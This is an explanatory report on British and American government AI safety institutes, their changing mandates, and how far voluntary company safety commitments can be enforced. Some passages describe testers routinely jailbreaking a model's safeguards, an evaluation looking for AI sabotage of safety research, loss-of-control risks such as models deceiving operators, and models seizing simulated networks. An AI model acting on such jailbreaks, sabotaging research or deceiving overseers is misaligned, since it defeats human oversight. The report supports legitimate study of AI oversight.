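# Government AI safety institutes: how their mandates changed and whether voluntary safety commitments can be enforced

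## What AI safety institutes are and what they were founded to do, 2023–2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other, around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. Both work mainly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The British body (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

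In 2023 the companies that made frontier models did most of the testing themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired Britain's first testing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, warned in one of its progress reports (2023) that without a neutral third party "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". In the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), ministers also argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

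### One test, step by step

An institute's basic work is to get access to a model, test it for dangerous abilities and report the results. The two institutes did this together in October 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic.

In August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each sets a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic then gave both institutes access to the new Sonnet for a limited period before its release on 22 October.

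US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they used that time to test four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the safeguards that should stop the model from answering harmful requests. Staff began with a rehearsal on a "development set" of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, and fixed a few more bugs they found when reviewing the results. The rehearsal matters because users have months to learn how to get the best out of a model, and a tester who takes the first answer will underestimate what it can do.

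Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testing software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model returns some reasoning and a proposed next action. The software turns the proposal into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps. The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering software. Where a user could easily check success and try again, the institutes scored the model by "Pass@N", the fraction of tasks it solved at least once in N attempts.

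NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), against 14 (35%) for the best comparison model. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error of the mean across tasks. For 13 successes in 40 this comes to roughly seven percentage points, so the gap is too small to show which model was better. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them its own, and found that the model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model.

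The model did worse than human experts on most multiple-choice biology questions. Once US AISI gave it software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. The clearest result was that both institutes could get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. US AISI succeeded in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI reported that it could get past the safeguards routinely.

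US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their report on 19 November, four weeks after it. The arrangement did not make the release depend on the findings. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release. They also gave two reasons to think the scores understate what the model could do: their period of access was short, and they spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would cost. The results of such a test are therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's abilities than an upper bound.

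The range of tests has since changed. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 in three of the four areas, leaving out safeguards. By April 2026, the British institute was testing what models tend to do as well as what they can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research.

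### Five things that can change separately

Governments have renamed, moved and changed the funding of these bodies several times. Distinguishing a body's name, mandate, legal basis, budget and powers helps readers avoid reading too much or too little into each change. The name is only what the government calls the body. The mandate is its list of official tasks, which may differ from what its staff do day to day. The legal basis is the instrument that created it, such as an act of a legislature or a minister's decision. The budget is the money it can actually spend, not sums that politicians have promised or a law has merely permitted. Its powers are what it can make others do, such as hand over a model or delay a release.

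An institute's name, legal basis and budget can change while its mandate and powers stay roughly the same, as a recent US bill shows. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a measure in June 2026 to write the American centre into law. The bill would rename the centre, give it a statute and permit spending of $20 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the centre would largely go on doing what it already does, with more stability and slightly more money.

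### Britain: from taskforce to institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. It was named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. When ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair that June, its aims included both growth and safety. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, AI companies had promised it "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Hogarth found only one researcher in the department with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, by his count, the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined.

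On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the original £100 million was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI, and that the new name acknowledged the team's role in judging risk at the frontier. On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Donelan, sent the House of Lords a paper on the institute's functions and scope on 2 November (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The research team moved to the institute, while the taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability, stayed in the department. In about seven months, the team was renamed twice and its mandate narrowed from adoption and safety to safety alone.

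Within safety, though, the mandate was very wide. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Early evaluations were likely to cover four areas:

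- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, from cybercrime and weapons to large-scale disinformation
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- the strength of safeguards and the security of the systems themselves
- loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people try to intervene

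The department also defined its terms in 2023. "AI safety" meant preventing harms of every kind, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. Both were in scope. Under these definitions, an institute for AI security alone would have dealt only with protecting AI systems. The institute that now has that name uses "security" in a broader sense. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute*.

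Ministers said that the institute was not a regulator, that it would take no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. It depended for access on a promise companies had made to the taskforce, and the department wrote only that it "will seek" the same for the institute. Funding was more secure, at least on paper, because the government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed that much.

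### The United States: an institute inside a standards agency

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can use only powers that the Constitution or existing law provides. It was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

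Section 4.1 of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely. The work included guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, and procedures for red-teaming, which means attacking a system in an organised way to find its flaws. NIST is a standards agency, and this work placed no binding requirements on companies.

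In Section 4.2, Biden went further and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or evade human control. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents certain powers over industry. It did not oblige companies to let government testers use their models.

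The U.S. Department of Commerce announced US AISI on 1 November in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would support the department's responsibilities under the order, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. This mandate was more technical than the British one and did not include its long list of social harms. Sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the order assign their work to the Secretary and to NIST and mention no institute, so US AISI was the department's way of carrying out the order and had no separate basis in it.

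The US institute also had little money, with $10 million for fiscal year 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* complained that this was the smallest sum any of the comparable institutes had announced. Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, by which time the institute had been renamed.

### What it meant to have no statute

Neither institute was established by its own statute. There was a decent case for starting that way, because legislation is slow, models were improving quickly, and, as the British AI Safety Institute wrote on its first anniversary, "there was no playbook" for such a body. A law passed in 2023 might well have locked the institutes into the wrong tasks.

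The disadvantage was that whoever held office could redirect the work. Although the taskforce was described as a start-up inside government, it was legally just part of the science department. The department's ministers answered for it to Parliament, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. The institute that grew out of it was part of the same department until July 2026, when the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office in a general reshuffle of responsibilities, according to the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

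The lack of a statutory basis became a problem sooner in the United States. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups sent a Senate committee a letter with 50 signatories asking it to establish US AISI in statute. The Center for AI Policy warned that an agency could shrink or abolish by administrative decision anything it had set up that way. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The order had not created US AISI, so revoking it did not abolish the institute, but it ended the programme that the institute existed to support and the instruction to collect reports from companies.

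A statute would give the centre some protection, though less than its supporters sometimes imply. One House bill to establish it, in the text on BillSponsor, makes its creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could pass the bill and then give the centre little or no money.

The other consequence concerns access to companies' models. A government generally needs a law, not just a new institute, to impose new duties on private companies. Britain had no law for this purpose and still has none. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory powers of access among the gaps in British law, alongside a "power to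 stop". In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law creating broad authority to regulate AI. Transformer wrote that, in mid-2026, neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government had any legal obligation to listen to the American centre.

These problems are separate and need different solutions. An institute could have a secure statutory basis and still depend on invitations from companies. And as section 4.2 shows, a president can impose a duty on companies without creating a new body, if an existing law is broad enough.

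### From pledge to duty

An institute that cannot compel access depends on what companies have promised and on what happens when they break a promise. Here, a promise counts as enforceable if someone other than the company can obtain a remedy or penalize the company for breaking it. AI safety promises fall into four grades.

| Step | What it is | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A promise to a government or the public that no law required | Nobody has a legal remedy for the breach as such. Governments, customers, staff and the press can apply pressure |
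| Signed agreement | A document in which a company and an institute set the terms of access | Either signatory can protest or walk away. A court can help only if the text is legally binding |
| Contract | An exchange of promises that courts will enforce | The other party can sue for damages or sometimes for performance. Outsiders usually cannot |
| Statutory duty | An obligation that a law imposes, whether or not the company agrees | A regulator or prosecutor, with fines or orders. Some laws also let injured people sue |

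In June 2023 companies pledged to give Britain's taskforce access, and American companies made pledges of their own at the White House that July. The memoranda of understanding of August 2024 are signed agreements, but such memoranda normally record intentions, and whether a court would enforce one depends on its wording. In practice, a memorandum improves on a pledge by identifying a counterpart who knows what the company agreed to and will notice if it doesn't provide a model.

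Biden's reporting requirement belongs at the bottom of the table, with the qualification that its force came from a statute a president had chosen to use. He also stated in section 13 of the order that it created no right any party could enforce in court, so a citizen or a rival company could not have used it to make a developer report. Only the government could enforce the requirement, and a new president dropped it in January 2025.

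Only the last row of the table gives the public a role in enforcement, and only under some laws. A person harmed by a model that nobody tested is not a party to the pledge or the memorandum, and usually not to the contract. The main exception is indirect. A company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may be deceiving its customers or investors, and older laws against deception apply whether or not the promise was voluntary.

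## What companies promised governments, 2023–2024

Between July 2023 and August 2024, the companies that build frontier models made four sets of promises to governments: the first at the White House, the next two at summits in Britain and South Korea, and the last in separate agreements with US AISI. The public texts are short, and whether anyone could show that a company broke a promise depends largely on how they are worded.

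| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | US AISI agreements, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Seven companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | Companies took part in a joint statement, with no individual undertakings | 16 companies at first, 20 organisations later | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| To whom | The Biden administration and the public | Ten countries and the European Union | The British and South Korean governments | US AISI |
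| Main act | Test new models, protect their weights, publish reports on them | Collaborate on safety testing | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model whose risks stay too high | Give access to major new models before and after release |
| Deadline | None | None for companies | The AI summit in France (February 2025) for the framework, none for the rest | Before release, with no public number of days |
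| How a breach could be seen | A missing report; most other breaches only from inside the company | No specific act to miss | A missing framework; a crossed threshold only if the company reveals it | The institute would notice, the public might not |
| Remedy named | None | None | None | None made public |

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list comes from the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies would:

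- test models for dangerous abilities and social harms, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what new models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
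- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

None of the eight commitments has a date or a penalty. The Associated Press noted the same day, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023), that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The commitments also set no conditions for release. The administration's introduction says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before the public gets them, but under the commitments a company could test a model, find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, lists principles for release decisions and a position on open-sourcing models among the notable omissions.

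The commitments were narrower than the White House's press summary suggested. The summary stated that the companies would test their AI systems before release and listed no exceptions. But CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, pointed out that under the accompanying document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models as examples of that frontier.

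This limit has two possible readings. If "the frontier" means the models on the market in July 2023, the commitments came to cover nearly every serious new model within a year or two. If the frontier moves as models improve, the commitments cover only a model that is better than all others at the time, and a company that releases the second-best model has no obligations for it. The word "overall" makes the limit harder to apply, because a new model may be better than its rivals at programming and worse at biology, and no one was responsible for deciding which models were covered.

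Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compares a new model with the company's own best model instead of the industry's. This test is stricter for a company behind the leaders, because its next flagship model counts even if GPT-4 is better.

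The September wording is softer elsewhere. Companies would give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information consistently with their "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality clause in one of its contracts as a reason to share less. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to 16, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

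In both versions, the companies say they intend the promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". An intention is weaker than an undertaking. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company might argue that a European or Californian law ended its promise. It also does not specify whether a law that required safety reports but not watermarks would end all eight commitments or only one. The clause does not tie the promises to the Biden administration, so a change of president did not end them.

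The lack of deadlines is a bigger weakness. The companies agreed to develop watermarks or other marks of origin, and to apply them to content from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The duty to mark content begins only when a company finishes the tool, and there is no deadline for finishing it, so a company can delay indefinitely without being late.

The commitment to publish reports is easier to check because anyone can see whether a report exists. For each significant new public release within scope, companies promised to publish a report covering their safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But a report published three months after the model arguably still meets the commitment, and a company may leave out findings on dangerous abilities if it thinks publishing them would be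 irresponsible. The security commitment is much harder to check. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, and outsiders would probably learn of a failure only after a leak.

OpenAI, one of the signatories, also published the text on its website, in *Moving AI governance forward*. It had therefore made the statement to its customers as well as to the president, which could matter under laws against deception.

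### The understanding at Bletchley

The White House commitments provide for testing by outside experts but do not mention government testers. Government testing was the subject of a session at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, the second day of Britain's AI Safety Summit. The UK government, as host, summarised the session in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

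The wording is cautious throughout, and no company promises to give a government a model. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to design and run safety tests, and that governments have an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations happen before and after release. They expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The closest thing to a deadline applied to UK AISI, which was to build its evaluation process in time for the following year's models.

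The UK government described the outcome to the press in firmer terms, as a move away from leaving safety judgments solely to the companies. Others understood it as a promise of access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* states that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet done so.

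Judging by the published statement alone, the three companies had broken no promises, though they may have said more in private than the British government wrote down. The "early or priority access" that companies had offered Britain's taskforce in June 2023 is closer to a real promise, but the public knows of it only from a phrase in a government announcement.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to a text that goes further than the two before it. Nine were American. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government had added more organisations to its list of signatories by 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20, including Nvidia.

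The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats all eight White House topics in one paragraph as "current best practices". A Chinese company therefore signed up to a list that American companies had first agreed with Biden.

The new part, which has no equivalent in the White House text, covers severe risks. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. It would set thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

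Outsiders have a much weaker role. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations, consult their home governments on thresholds, and share unpublished details with those governments, in each case "as appropriate". These are three of the phrase's four uses in the eight numbered paragraphs. Companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could fulfil that promise by explaining that no outsider takes part.

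Under the text, a company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain had helped broker the commitments and had the best-known testing institute, but none of the 16 companies had its headquarters there, unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google.

### A precise clause and a vague one

The promise to publish a safety framework by the summit in France is the most precise clause in any of the public texts. It applies to a named list of companies, requires an action that outsiders can see, and has a deadline. That deadline had no calendar date when the companies signed, but the summit took place in February 2025.

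A reader can check this promise using only the list of signatories and their websites. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, collected the published documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They range from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework. The next step is to check each document for the promised thresholds, the reasons for them, examples of intolerable situations, and a procedure for a model that crosses a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) goes further and scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria each.

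The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a signatory without such a model could still argue that it had nothing to write a framework about. This argument is not very convincing, because the promise to publish applies to the organisation and has no exception for those behind the frontier. A more serious limit is that the clause requires only publication, so a company that publishes a thin document on time has kept its promise.

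The promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" sounds much stronger but is much harder to check. It applies "in the extreme", when a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold. The company sets that threshold and judges whether the model has reached it and whether safeguards bring the risk back down.

Suppose a company sets its threshold as "substantial" help to a novice in making a biological weapon. In its trial, 30 of 100 novices complete a difficult step with the model, compared with 20 of 100 without it. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about six points, so the company can fairly call the result inconclusive. It can also say that a ten-point difference isn't substantial, or accept that the model has reached the threshold and conclude that filtering its answers solves the problem.

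An outsider who disagrees would have to dispute each of these judgments, probably without the data. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets more than the benefit to society justifies. The company also makes the first judgment about whether this exception applies.

If the company had instead promised to hold back any model that raised the measured success rate by more than five points in a trial run by UK AISI, releasing this one would plainly be a breach. The Seoul text allows thresholds this exact but does not require them. In a note on definitions, the governments and companies agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not say who would do the assessing.

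The companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explain the change publicly. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the Seoul commitments. This is a weakness, though critics can challenge the published reasons. Holding a company to the commitments therefore depended largely on frameworks that most signatories had not yet written.

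### The testing agreements with US AISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with US AISI that mainly concerned access to models, which the earlier texts had left vague. According to NIST, which announced the memoranda on 29 August, they provide for access before and after release and for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, together with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says the agreements "go deeper" than the White House commitments because they allow the government to review models.

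The public knows the institute's agreements with the companies almost entirely through NIST's announcement, and neither side appears to have published the texts. NIST did not explain which models count as "major", how long before release the institute receives them, or what happens if a company does not provide one.

The memoranda's legal force is uncertain for the same reason, though the label "memorandum of understanding" suggests that they have little. NIST describes such memoranda as "non-binding" in a table of the agreements it uses, although that entry concerns state agencies and public universities. NETL, a federal energy laboratory, tells prospective partners that its own memoranda are not legally binding and that specific tasks belong in other kinds of agreement. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, also called the two AI memoranda non-binding.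 Probably no court would order either company to hand over a model.

NIST had a more formal option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which has its own basis in federal statute and which NIST uses with companies. A CRADA can keep research results confidential for up to five years and give the company an option on an exclusive licence to government inventions. In its CRADA template, NIST (2018) promises to use a partner's proprietary information only for the agreed research and not to share it without written consent unless the law requires it. These terms mostly protect the company, so a more formal agreement would not necessarily have given the institute a stronger claim to the company's next model.

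The public may find it harder to detect a breach of a memorandum than a breach of a pledge. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but only the institute and the company know whether a model arrived in time for proper testing. An institute that relies on the company's goodwill also has a reason to complain privately.

Testing also did not require a memorandum with US AISI. FedScoop reported that UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with US AISI, two months before Anthropic signed an agreement with the US institute. The August agreements made access a standing arrangement, which helps an institute plan its staff and computing time.

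The 2024 texts are no longer in force in their original form. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls the improvements companies make under such agreements "voluntary".

### The case for starting with pledges, and the case against

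The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments was speed. Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the White House announced voluntary commitments in July. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argued that binding rules would take much longer, and that in the meantime the pledges gave "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later action.

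Pledges could also cover companies in several countries. The Biden administration consulted 20 countries on its text, and no single parliament could have imposed the Seoul commitments on companies in California, Paris, Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Beijing. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility of the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected them to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

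Garfinkel's expectation has some support. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, legislation now uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. Lawmakers regulating severe AI risks in 2023 would have had far fewer examples to work from.

Critics mainly worried that pledges would replace law. GovAI researchers wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether the White House commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Few of the people involved argued that the pledges were enough. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called them a "small but positive first step" in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul text but said other regulatory measures would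 obviously have to accompany it.

Voluntary commitments meant as a first step can give governments a reason to delay binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British science department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The United States still had no broad federal AI law in 2025, though Congress might well have passed nothing even without the pledges.

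The objection that companies were setting their own standards is harder to answer, because under the Seoul commitments they chose their own thresholds and could revise them. If a legislature later requires each company to follow its own framework, breaking a promise will have legal consequences, but the law won't make a vague threshold any more precise.

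## Britain's change from "safety" to "security", from February 2025

On 14 February 2025, nine months after the British government helped to broker the Seoul commitments, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle was technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024. The government published the details that day in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025). Ten days later Kyle sent Parliament a written statement and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. His accounts of the change in the speech, the statement and the letter differ in important ways.

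### What Kyle announced

According to the press release, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make sexual abuse images of children. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess frontier models. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

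In the same press release, the government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the uses of AI. The one Anthropic had signed with US AISI six months earlier covered testing. The government's new Sovereign AI unit and the company would share ideas on how AI could improve public services and speed up science, and ministers wanted similar agreements with other AI companies to raise productivity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped to explore how government agencies could use its assistant Claude, which could make the company a supplier to the government that tested its models. He also said Anthropic would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

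In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said his department would handle the work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so the institute can test one without the developer's permission. In the UK Government's written statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but said Britain had to examine models from every country, probably with Chinese models in mind.

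### The old and new mandates compared

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's documents, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Listed under misuse | Listed first |
| Crime | Cybercrime listed under misuse | Fraud and child sexual abuse named, with a new team |
| Disinformation | Listed under misuse | Not mentioned by name |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed under effects on society | Excluded, with the department covering them elsewhere |
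| Psychological harm, privacy, damage to democracy | Listed under effects on society | Neither excluded nor listed as tasks |
| Safeguards and security of AI systems | Listed | Not listed separately, but work with the National Cyber Security Centre continues |
| Loss of control | Listed | Missing from the press release, present in the letter and statement |
| Power over companies | None | None |

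The press release probably misled people about loss of control. Every danger it lists involves a person using AI to do harm, so readers could reasonably conclude that the institute had stopped studying models that escape human control. But in the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

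In the press release, he also described the exclusion of bias as a decision about the institute's future focus, but in the written statement he said the new name reflected the priorities that staff "have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, likewise said that its focus had been on security from the start. That is wrong about the 2023 mandate, which included bias and discrimination, but closer to the truth about the institute's work, since none of the four areas in the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet concerned bias. The change of name brought the official mandate nearer to what the testers were already doing.

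### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Its later output supports him on loss of control. For example, its April 2026 tests for sabotage of safety research dealt with a danger that involves no criminal or hostile state. In September 2026, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that the institute's purposes included working with developers "to strengthen security and alignment before models are released" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend.

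The clearest evidence that the institute had not narrowed its work to crime and cyberattacks is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which its directors sent on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

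Some research on social effects also continued. A UK Government report from the institute, published in December 2025, found that a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support, a subject closer to the "psychological harm" of the 2023 list than to anything in the Munich announcement. The report also found that AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work they could not do before.

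In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (slightly more than fivefold a year). The newest models were well ahead of that trend. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

By December, two OpenAI models had also passed the much harder test. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both had taken over a simulated company network in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country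 could pass'*, the attacks took five hours. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A company with alert security staff would be harder to attack, but few companies could have relied on the cost of an attack to deter attackers.

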